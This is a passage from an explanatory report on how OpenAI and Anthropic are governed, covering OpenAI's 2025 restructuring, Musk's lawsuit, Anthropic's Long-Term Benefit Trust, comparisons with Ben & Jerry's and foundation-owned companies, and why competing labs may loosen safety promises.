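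Shareholders who qualify to sue will still find it hard to win. Directors satisfy the balancing duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and reached a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. Unless the company's certificate provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who gets the balance wrong has not acted in bad faith or disloyally. This rule makes it easy for a company to shield its directors from damages.

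A PBC must also report to shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The directors choose the objectives and the standards for measuring progress toward them, and they don't have to publish the report unless the company's rules require it.

### OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control

In 2024 OpenAI planned to move control of its business from a nonprofit charity to a public benefit corporation (PBC). The plan leaked, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review on 9 October. OpenAI published the plan in late December. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would own shares in it and fund charitable work in fields like health care and education. The nonprofit would have been very rich but would have had no more say over AGI than any other minority shareholder.

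In April 2025 a group of lawyers, AI experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees asked Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop the plan. Their open letter, published by Not For Private Gain, rests on an argument with four steps:

1. The nonprofit's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and building AGI is only one way to pursue it.
2. The directors may not approve a transaction that clearly threatens this purpose, even if none of them has a financial interest in it.
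3. Control of one of the world's leading AI companies serves the purpose better than any amount of money could.
4. Giving up control would therefore breach the directors' duty at any price.

Most of the dispute is about the third step. The nonprofit's board had used its control against management once, in November 2023, and lost within five days. Someone might reasonably think that a charity with tens of billions of dollars to spend on safety research would do more good than one with control it couldn't use. The signatories could answer that this is a reason to repair the board's control, not to sell it. No court has decided whether any sum could compensate the charity for losing control.

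They also objected that only shareholders could sue over the balance between profit and public benefit, and that shareholders have strong financial reasons to want more profit. This is broadly right, though a few mission-minded investors could meet the $2 million threshold for suing if OpenAI went public.

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Jennings's office attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Officials tend to exaggerate their influence, but OpenAI also said it had decided after talking to them. Ten days after the announcement, having dropped the part of the plan its opponents objected to most, OpenAI wrote to Bonta's office that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with the law, and that many of those opponents' legal arguments failed when the facts were fairly described.

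The attorneys general spent the next months working out the details. Delaware hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the transaction. When the deal closed on 28 October 2025, both states had agreed not to object, but neither had formally approved it. Their agreement came with conditions, which Not For Private Gain counts as 20 concessions.

OpenAI's origin as a charity made it harder for the company to curb its guardians' power. Fried and Reiter point out that it tried to do so in 2025 and had difficulty because two states regulated the nonprofit.

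### The terms of October 2025

The table is based on Not For Private Gain's comparison of the structure OpenAI had, the one it proposed and the one it got.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ranks above profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full control | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints the directors and can halt releases |
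| What attorneys general oversee | All that the nonprofit controls | Almost nothing in the business | The nonprofit's use of its powers, and the agreed conditions |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a warrant |
| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | The company | The company, subject to the nonprofit's safety powers |

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company and can remove any of them. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. As long as the Foundation owns 26% of the shares and votes against a removal, the others would need about 90% of the remaining shares to succeed. Only the Foundation can fill the empty seats. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the stated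 mission, sell the business or create new shares that vote on directors.

The company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. Read literally, this rule prevents them from considering even the financial interest of the Foundation, which is a large stockholder. But a director might argue that money is still relevant because a richer Foundation could do more for humanity, and no court has ruled on that argument.

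The rule's scope depends on what counts as safety and security. Not For Private Gain criticises the rule for not clearly covering other conflicts, such as those over lobbying. A director might therefore be free to weigh profit when OpenAI decides whether to oppose a safety law, but not when it decides whether to release a dangerous model.

The Foundation's safety and security committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The committee does not have to publicly approve each release, and the document detailing its powers is unpublished. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that under OpenAI's safety framework the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision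 on a release. Part-time directors therefore have to notice a problem and intervene in time.

The power to halt releases also cannot prevent some dangers. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, so stopping a release would not have prevented it. The committee also has authority over model development and could have demanded stronger precautions for tests.

### The Foundation's wealth and its Class N share

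The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion when the deal closed. At the May 2026 valuation it would be worth around $220 billion, or somewhat less if new share issues have diluted it. That is more than twice the Gates Foundation's endowment.

The Foundation's warrant would be triggered by a tenfold rise in OpenAI's share price, which requires growth of about 17% a year for 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when the public needs caution. The Foundation's existing stake gives it the same reason, since at the May valuation, a delay that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost it about $22 billion.

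The Foundation's control comes from a special share class, Class N, rather than from its 26% stake. Bracy and Orson Aguilar point out in their commentary, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026), that the Foundation could sell the entire stake and still choose the board. Both belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations, and they want the US securities regulator to make OpenAI explain this risk clearly to investors before any listing.

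A controller with no money at stake would be better for the mission, though investors have reason to dislike one. A Foundation that had sold its shares would lose no money by delaying a model, except any value left in the warrant.

The Foundation's board can also give up the Class N share. It must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to an amendment that cuts the share's rights. The notice gives the state time to go to court but no power to veto the decision.

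Not For Private Gain argues that the Foundation's power to hire and fire mainly protects the company's leadership from large shareholders such as Microsoft, if most of the Foundation's directors are loyal to the company first. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off Musk's takeover bid.

OpenAI's Class N shares give the Foundation control regardless of its financial interest, while Anthropic's shares of the same name give their holders a financial interest without an ordinary vote.

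### The first year under the new terms

The memorandum gave the Foundation a year to find a second director who did not also sit on the company's board. On 9 September 2026, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Christiano attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

Two of the Foundation's eleven directors, Christiano and Kolter, now sit only on its board. The other nine are also directors of the company, and Christiano and Kolter would need the support of four of them to carry a vote that the company's management opposed. These nine owe one set of duties to a charity and another to a business with profit-seeking shareholders, and OpenAI must give them annual training on the difference.

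The overlap should make the Foundation's directors better informed, because they also sit on the company's board. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 relied heavily on what one executive told another. But Kolter and Christiano can learn most of the same things as observers, so the Foundation could have had informed directors with fewer divided loyalties.

Critics of the restructuring published the *OpenAI Report Card* for its first anniversary. They judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements on nonprofit control but not the intent behind them. They called Christiano's appointment last-minute, though it came about seven weeks before the deadline, and suspected that OpenAI wanted good publicity after the Hugging Face incident. Even if that was a motive, Christiano knows far more about AI safety than most company directors, and Not For Private Gain had asked for a new director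 with relevant expertise.

Their complaints about conflicts of interest are more serious. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, also runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI. Altman has more than $2 billion in about nine companies that deal with OpenAI. The critics call this a pattern of self-dealing. The holdings bear on which directors count as independent, but they don't show that OpenAI paid too much or that the interested directors made the decision. The memorandum requires a majority of independent directors and lets the company's own board decide who qualifies.

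On safety, the critics list four teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years, the last of them its Preparedness team, shortly before the Hugging Face incident. Closing a team may mean that its work has stopped or that other teams have taken it over, and outsiders can't easily tell which. The report card also overstates the Foundation's obligations. It says the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and fund the safety committee properly. The memorandum has no such clause, but it does require the company to supply whatever staff and services the Foundation reasonably needs. The Foundation makes the final decision on what those are, so it is responsible if the committee is short of staff.

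OpenAI gives a more favourable account. The OpenAI Foundation describes itself as built to spread AI's benefits and prepare for its dangers, with programmes in life sciences, AI resilience and support for civil society. It was recruiting staff in August 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also asked California's governor for stronger safety rules, including shutdown controls and independent audits. These efforts may be sincere, but they provide little evidence of how the Foundation supervises the company. The best evidence is still Kolter's testimony about the two delays the committee requested.

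### Musk's lawsuit

While the attorneys general negotiated, Elon Musk was trying to enforce the mission as a donor. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the donations had no conditions attached. If that is right, Musk was an ordinary donor with no trust to enforce.

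The trial began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. On 18 May, after deliberating for about two hours, a nine-person federal jury unanimously found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports.

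OpenAI won, but the jury did not decide whether it had broken a promise or whether its restructuring was lawful. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jurors also did not rule on the claim that Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach, or on OpenAI's defence that Musk's own conduct disqualified him. The judge had kept the attorneys general's agreements with OpenAI out of evidence, so the trial did not test those either.

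The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reported that Musk would take the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested the appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported that a week later Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the trial on antitrust claims. No ruling on the appeal had been reported by early December 2026.

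Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem for anyone who wants to stop mission drift. By August 2021, three years before Musk filed the federal case, OpenAI had already created its capped-profit company and licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft. A donor may have too little evidence of a breach to sue at the first worrying step, but may miss the deadline by waiting for a clear pattern. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring such claims, which is another reason the state is better placed than a donor to enforce a charity's mission.

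### Whether the attorneys general can enforce the terms

The new terms are clearly stronger than the plan they replaced. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks so, and Not For Private Gain calls them a "substantial improvement" even though it opposed the restructuring. The December 2024 plan would have left the attorneys general with a grant-making charity to supervise and almost no authority over the company. They can now challenge the Foundation's directors for keeping company directors who undermine the mission, or for allowing the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. They also have a signed agreement with OpenAI, which California can enforce in a San Francisco court and which ends only if both sides consent.

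The terms are formally weaker than OpenAI's previous structure, in which the nonprofit controlled the whole business, but they may lead to closer supervision in practice. Previously, the attorneys general had powers they could choose to use. Now, senior people from the company must be available to the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's board must be available twice a year.

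The attorneys general may lack the means to enforce the terms. State charity offices are mostly small, and they usually deal with fraudulent fundraisers and looted endowments, not with tests of AI models. They also depend on OpenAI for most of what they know about the company. According to California's memorandum, the state relied solely on OpenAI's information and representations when it decided not to object. Aprill says it is "really hard to know" how well such a company is governed, because so little has to be public.

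California can hire outside experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review transactions that require 21 days' notice, such as a change of control or a change to the company's mission. A model release requires no such notice, so the state would have to pay for any expert it hired to judge whether the safety committee should have stopped one.

The attorneys general also have other interests. California's memorandum opens with several paragraphs about jobs and tax revenue and commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in the state. An official who values those things may hesitate to halt a major product. Attorneys general are also elected, so a successor may care less about AI.

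The sceptic's case is too pessimistic about large corporate changes. Two state attorneys general made OpenAI abandon its plan to end nonprofit control, without going to trial. But OpenAI needed their cooperation, because SoftBank's full investment depended on finishing the restructuring that year. The attorneys general had the most bargaining power before the restructuring closed, as DeepMind's founders did before they sold to Google, and they may now have to sue to get anything more from OpenAI.

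California's attorney general told EyesOnOpenAI, in reply to a public records request, that an investigation of OpenAI was under way, and later announced an investigation into the Hugging Face incident. To win a case over the safety committee's decisions, the attorney general would probably have to prove that the directors put commercial interests ahead of the mission or never properly considered the danger. Not For Private Gain recommends that the committee write down its reasons at the time of each important decision. The memorandum doesn't require this, so an investigator may find little evidence of why the committee let a model go ahead.

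## Trustees and other mission guardians

Attorneys general can step in only occasionally, so OpenAI and Anthropic also rely on people inside their structures to protect the mission. A mission guardian is a person or body, not chosen by investors, with power to put the mission ahead of investors' returns. The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit and the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are mission guardians.

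A guardian can fail by yielding. The company needs money, and its founders and staff want it to grow, while the guardian gains little by standing in their way. Most critics of these structures expect this. A guardian can also overreach, using its power in a way that damages both the investors and the mission. Fried and Reiter, two legal scholars at Harvard, think other scholars have neglected this danger. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

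1. Guardians choose their own successors, and investors cannot replace them, so they answer to nobody.
2. Nobody can measure benefit to society as they can measure profit, so a company can't reward guardians for pursuing the mission well.
3. People with power but no accountability and no useful incentives may do too much as well as too little.

Fried and Reiter reserve the term "double trouble" for cases where guardians harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what the guardians wanted. Guardians who cost investors money but advance the mission have done their job. The argument shows that double trouble can happen, but not that it is likely. Plenty of charities are well run even though their directors are self-appointed and get no performance pay. The case for worrying therefore depends on what guardians have done in practice.

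### Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded their ice cream company in Vermont in 1978 and kept control through special shares after it went public in 1984. By 1999 the share price had fallen almost 50% from its peak. Unilever, the consumer goods conglomerate, bought the company in 2000 and agreed to an unusual board as part of the deal.

Unilever filled two of the board's 11 seats. Independent directors held the other nine. They elected one another and their successors, and only a majority of them could remove one of their number. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The board was responsible for the company's social mission, its charitable giving and the integrity of the brand, and it could block any use of the trademark that it reasonably thought would damage that integrity.

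This worked tolerably for about twenty years. The directors launched flavours in support of progressive causes. By their own account, they also stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008. They sometimes considered suing Unilever, but the two sides kept their quarrels private.

The open conflict was about Israel. Avi Zinger, a businessman, had made and sold the ice cream there under licence since the late 1980s, including in territory that Israel has occupied since 1967. In July 2020 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. Zinger could not stop selling in the settlements alone, because Israeli law forbids a company to discriminate between customers by location. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, a Unilever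 appointee, added a promise to stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The directors had not wanted this promise and publicly disowned it.

At least half a dozen American states then ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. New York's main fund alone held $111 million of its shares. Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving Zinger everything needed to run the business in Israel and the occupied territories, including the rights to the Hebrew and Arabic names. Zinger had previously needed Ben & Jerry's consent to renew the licence, but could now sell the ice cream there permanently.

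The directors sued Unilever the following month and settled in December. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on almonds from Palestinian farmers. But the two sides soon disagreed over Mittal's choice of charities. An arbitrator ruled in March 2024 that Unilever had acted reasonably when it first refused consent. The directors sued again that November, alleging among other things that Unilever had blocked their public statements.

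In December 2025 Unilever finished separating its ice cream brands into a new company, the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum limited Ben & Jerry's independent directors to nine years in office, including years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. It also required the remaining independent directors to sign its code of conduct, but they resigned instead. By late January 2026 only the two company appointees were left. Magnum reportedly planned to appoint a new independent chair, who would choose new directors. The former directors asked the court to let them challenge the changes.

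### What two failures can show

Fried and Reiter count OpenAI's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 as the second case of double trouble. OpenAI's investors nearly lost everything, and researchers with a reputation for caring about safety later left to start competing companies. Anthropic is the third company on their list, but they think its shareholders can remove the guardians. The other two companies, whose investors had no such power, both had a crisis, and Fried and Reiter expect few others to copy them.

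Two failures in two cases prove little. If each such arrangement had a 25% chance of failing, both would still fail about one time in 16. Ben & Jerry's guardians also lasted 21 years before the open break, and OpenAI's lasted more than four. Fried and Reiter include only companies whose missions conflict sharply with investors' interests, so the sharp conflicts they find are unsurprising.

The harm to investors at Ben & Jerry's is hard to measure. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, but it also published disappointing results that month. Its chief executive announced his retirement in 2022, after Unilever had failed to buy the consumer health business of the drug company GSK and an activist investor had joined the board. The boycott probably contributed little to either the fall in market value or his retirement.

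The directors failed completely if they meant to stop sales in the occupied territories, but partly succeeded if they meant to end the company's own involvement. Ben & Jerry's no longer licenses the business there, and Zinger did not get the English trademarks. Fried and Reiter suggest that taking a stand may have mattered more to the directors than succeeding.

They also argue that the directors went beyond a mission that had focused on issues such as sustainability, family farms and hormone-free milk, and that the company's articles describe as nonpartisan. But the same articles also include eliminating injustice in "international communities". A determined director could use that wording to justify a great deal, and could justify even more with a mission to benefit humanity.

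Fried and Reiter's label for guardians whom investors cannot remove, "fully insulated", doesn't fit Ben & Jerry's very well either. Unilever sold the Israeli business without the directors' consent and stopped funding the company's charitable foundation. Magnum then pushed the directors out, though a court may still decide that it had no right to. The directors had a legal say over the trademark, but Unilever's chief executive controlled the staff and the website. At OpenAI, the board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but couldn't keep the staff. In both cases the guardians announced a decision that they could not carry out. This suggests a different lesson from Fried and Reiter's, which is that guardians may do the most damage when they have less power in practice than on paper. If so, taking away more of their power would not help.

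In a footnote to Fried and Reiter's paper, Fried discloses having been an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes it covers, but doesn't say which dispute or for which side. The paper's account of the Israeli affair also relies heavily on Unilever's court filings, though it cites the directors' complaints too. These are reasons to be careful with the paper's judgements about who was at fault, but they don't cast doubt on the dates or the terms of the agreements.

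### Foundation-owned companies

Guardians have a much better record at companies that foundations or trusts control. Denmark and Germany have many such companies, and the United States has a few.

| Company | Who controls the votes | Outside investors | Who benefits from the profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk, Danish drug maker | A foundation, with about three quarters of the votes | Yes, with most of the shares | Investors, and the foundation's grants for science and humanitarian work |
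| Hershey, American chocolate maker | A trust, with about 80% of the votes | Yes | Investors, and a school for children from poor families |
| Bosch, German engineering group | A separate body of trustees, with about 93% of the votes | Practically none | Mainly a charitable foundation, which owns about 94% of the shares but has no votes |
| Patagonia, American clothing company | A trust, with all the votes | None | An environmental nonprofit |

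Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied the Danish companies for decades. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen, Thomas Poulsen, Christa Børsting and Johan Kuhn compared them with companies under other kinds of ownership and found that the foundation-owned companies survived longer, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often. Supporters of foundation ownership often quote the group's figures, that about 60% of such companies survive for 40 years, compared with about 10% of others. In an earlier study of companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange, Thomsen and Caspar Rose (2004) found that those with foundation owners performed no worse than the rest.

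The survival gap probably overstates the foundations' effect, because founders give them companies that are already doing well. Danish foundations that own businesses also have a public regulator. And survival isn't the same as loyalty to a purpose, since a company can last a century by abandoning its original one.

Guardians have an easier job at these companies because their aims rarely conflict with making money. Hershey's trustees need dividends to run the school. Novo Nordisk's foundation used its power forcefully in 2025, replacing the chair and the other independent directors because it thought they had been too slow to respond to the company's commercial troubles in the United States. Many investors wanted the same thing. Bosch and Patagonia have hardly any outside investors and can pay for their own growth. An AGI organisation may need tens of billions of dollars from investors in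 a single year, and its guardians may have to give up a large part of its value because of a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

Trustees can go wrong even when their job is easy. In 2002 Hershey's trustees tried to sell the company because the school their trust funds had more than half of its wealth in Hershey stock. The chewing gum maker Wrigley offered about $12.5 billion. Pennsylvania's attorney general, worried about jobs in the town of Hershey, got a court order to stop the sale, and the trustees gave up. They had good financial reasons to sell, and it took an outsider with different interests to stop them.

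Henry Hansmann, of Yale Law School, and Thomsen found that Danish foundation-owned companies did better financially when the foundation kept more distance from the business, for example by having different people on the two boards. Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The Danish result is a correlation and concerns profit, but people who run a business tend to find it hard to judge it as an outsider would.

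### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders provided for a mission guardian, the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", in the company's first investment documents in 2021. The company turned it into the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023.

The LTBT is a purpose trust, a form allowed by Delaware law in which the trustees serve a stated aim rather than particular people. Its aim is to balance profit, the interests of the people affected and the mission, as Anthropic's directors must. Because the trust has no particular beneficiaries to enforce it, someone else must be able to. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the company's outside lawyers on the project, explains that Anthropic can do so, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough. The general public cannot, so if the trustees neglected humanity in favour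 of profit, only Anthropic and these shareholders, who would have profited, could sue them.

The trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have elected new members to one-year terms. Before electing a member, they must consult the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees may have no financial interest in Anthropic.

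The power of Anthropic's trustees comes from Class T shares, which have no economic rights but let the trust elect and remove a set number of directors. (The trust used to hold 1,000 of these shares and now holds one, with the same powers.) Anthropic introduced this power in stages so that it could correct mistakes in an untested design. At first the trust could elect one of five directors. Under the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding legal document, this rose to two in July 2024 and three that November, according to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). The board later grew to seven, of whom the trust elects four.

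Accounts differ on which directors the trust has chosen, partly because Anthropic did not say who had chosen Chris Liddell when it announced the appointment in February 2026. The answer can be worked out from the certificate. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a blog post that examines the version in force before the listing, identifies two seats for ordinary shareholders, held by Dario and Daniela Amodei, and one for investors with preferred shares, almost certainly held by Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. That left four seats for the trust. Reed Hastings and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, held two of them, so Liddell must have held another.

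The fourth had belonged to Jay Kreps, a software executive who resigned in May 2026, and was still empty in early October. Narasimhan had joined only in April, so by this count the trust's appointees had made up a majority of the board for about a month, although the trust had been entitled to a majority since November 2024. After Kreps left, they held three of the six occupied seats. The chief executive breaks ties under that certificate, so Dario Amodei could have outvoted them with the support of the other two directors.

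As loops notes, the certificate no longer contains an old voting rule that limited the trust's directors. Earlier versions required certain decisions, listed in a confidential agreement, to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the preferred investors' director. The trust's directors could not have taken those decisions on their own, because they would have made up 60% of the board with three of five seats, or 57% with four of seven.

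*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) cites a statement in the company's prospectus that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They can advise, and Anthropic must warn them before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. If they object, their strongest lawful response is to change the directors.

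### Who can overrule the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. It called this a "failsafe" for an experiment that might go wrong. The required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power, but Anthropic did not publish the figures.

In 2024, the critical website AI Lab Watch pointed out in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. This was a fair complaint. If 55% of shareholders could abolish the trust, it would have little real power, whereas a 95% threshold would make it almost impossible to abolish.

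The website then obtained the certificate of incorporation, which suggested a threshold nearer the top of that range. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, one route required 85% of the general voting power, excluding the trust's shares. The other required agreement from the founders, half of the earliest preferred shares and three quarters of the other voting preferred shares. Changing the trust's clauses in the certificate also required the approval of three quarters of the board. On a board of five that meant four directors, so at least two of the trust's three would have had to agree. AI Lab Watch was not sure this was the failsafe Anthropic had described, but if it was, investors would have found it very hard to remove the trust against the founders' wishes.

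By September 2026 the certificate no longer gave shareholders any way to override the trust. Turning the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and large majorities of several kinds of shareholder. loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was secret. On 22 October, when Anthropic was already courting investors, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

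Anthropic filed its prospectus four days later. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. The employees would vote with Class E shares, another new class, which Anthropic issues to staff but not to the co-founders. These shares carry no economic rights and give their holders a vote on only a few matters.

If this is right, outside shareholders can no longer use the failsafe without the support of the founders, who control the general vote. The failsafe began as a protection for shareholders against trustees who overreached. Fried and Reiter, writing in May 2026, before the filing, reassured investors that a supermajority of them could dismiss Anthropic's guardians. An investor who takes the warning about Ben & Jerry's seriously should be less comfortable with the new terms than with the old ones.

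The change helps the mission if outside investors are the main threat to it. It helps less if the founders are the threat, because the trust has to supervise people who can overrule it with their employees' help. Anthropic's staff hold ordinary shares as well as Class E, so they have money at stake, and at OpenAI in 2023 nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive against the guardians. But requiring the consent of Anthropic's staff is still a real check, because the company has attracted many people who worry about AI, and the founders would have to explain to them why the trustees were wrong.

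The balance will shift again if the founders' share lapses. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, in which case nearly everything would depend on who the trustees were. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

### What trustees need in order to act

Trustees can't stop something dangerous unless they know about it. Anthropic's trustees may ask the company for any information reasonably suited to their purpose. The company can refuse to protect customers' confidential information, or if answering would take clearly unreasonable effort. These exceptions are sensible enough, but the right to ask only helps trustees who know what to ask about. At least two of the trustees have demanding full-time jobs elsewhere. Part-time trustees could easily end up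 as dependent on one or two executives for information as OpenAI's directors were in 2023.

They also have to understand what they hear. Of the first five trustees, only Paul Christiano was an AI safety researcher. Christiano left in 2024 and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Lichtenberg lists the four trustees in office in October 2026:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
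- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

The group is impressive, and Bernanke knows better than almost anyone how to make huge decisions quickly with poor information. But none of the four has made a career in AI safety, although it is the first kind of expertise the prospectus lists for trustees. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees could hire experts, but independent advice may be hard to find because many of the people who know the most about Anthropic's models work for Anthropic or one of its competitors.

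Trustees' independence depends on how they are chosen and replaced, as well as on their having no financial stake. The company picked the first trustees, trustees have picked all the others, and the chief executive has a right to be consulted each time. One-year terms also let a majority of trustees quickly drop a colleague they find awkward. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence, and called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

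Turnover has been high, and only Shah remains from the original five trustees. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, joined in January 2026 and was no longer a trustee by October. Zach Robinson, who left when Cuéllar arrived, praised the leadership's commitment to safety in a statement that Anthropic published. The statement is weak evidence of that commitment, since companies don't usually publish criticism from people who are leaving. Because of the turnover, most of the trustees know the company less well than the managers they are supposed to oversee.

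Finally, the trustees have to learn of a decision in time to act on it. If they learned that Anthropic was about to release a model they thought was dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors to intervene, or replace them, and the directors would then have to order the chief executive to act, all before the release. Frazier had not seen any explicit requirement that such a decision go even to the board. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can halt a release itself.

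Anthropic expected the trustees to stay out of daily business and concentrate on rare, long-range questions, for example by making sure the company rewards its leaders for testing models carefully rather than for being first to market. This division of labour is reasonable if the trust appoints directors who will insist on such things. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Both have experience of large, closely regulated organisations, but neither is known for work on AI safety. The trust also left the fourth seat empty for months while Anthropic prepared for one of the largest stock market listings in history.

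The greater danger at Anthropic therefore seems to be that the trustees will yield. The trust was slow to fill its seats, and as far as outsiders know, it has never removed a director or forced the company to change course. It may have had no reason to, if the founders and trustees have agreed so far. But Ben & Jerry's also went twenty years without open conflict, although its directors came close to suing the owner at times.

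## Safety promises under competition

A trust or foundation may go years without using its powers. Meanwhile, an AGI organisation decides most questions about danger under its safety framework, the published policy on tests and safeguards that its own executives wrote. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each loosened a promise about safety or misuse, usually when the promise had become harder to keep.

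### What a safety framework promises

Most frameworks consist of conditional promises. If tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company will add particular safeguards before going further. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, also required the company to pause development and deployment if the safeguards weren't ready, until they were. The approach makes sense because people find it easier to agree on a limit before there is a finished product to hold back.

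Stokel-Walker reports that at OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides based on advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group, unless the nonprofit's safety committee steps in. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes an exception when the company wants to go ahead mainly because its model would add little to the danger that rivals' models already pose. Both the board and the trust must then approve the report that sets out the risks. This gives the trustees a veto where competition is most likely to weaken a promise, but the board only has to consult them before changing the policy itself.

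Under California's law, large AI developers must also follow the safety frameworks they publish. They can still rewrite a framework if they publish the new version and justify the change, so it constrains a chief executive much less than a product manager. Anthropic uses a separate document to meet its legal duties, so much of its own policy remains voluntary.

### Why two companies may both drop a promise

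Suppose companies A and B have each promised to spend three extra months testing every new model. Together they earn $20 billion, which they split equally if they release at the same time. If only one skips the tests, it reaches customers first and earns $14 billion, leaving $6 billion for the other.

Each company that skips the tests also adds three percentage points to the chance of a disaster, which would cost each company $100 billion. Skipping the tests therefore costs the company that skips them and its rival an average of $3 billion each.

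| | B keeps its promise | B drops its promise |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its promise | A $10 billion, B $10 billion | A $3 billion, B $11 billion |
| A drops its promise | A $11 billion, B $3 billion | A $4 billion, B $4 billion |

Whatever B does, dropping the promise gains A $4 billion in sales and adds $3 billion of risk, so A is $1 billion better off. The same is true of B, so both drop it and each ends up with $4 billion instead of $10 billion. This can happen even if neither company is reckless, because each ignores what its decision costs the other.

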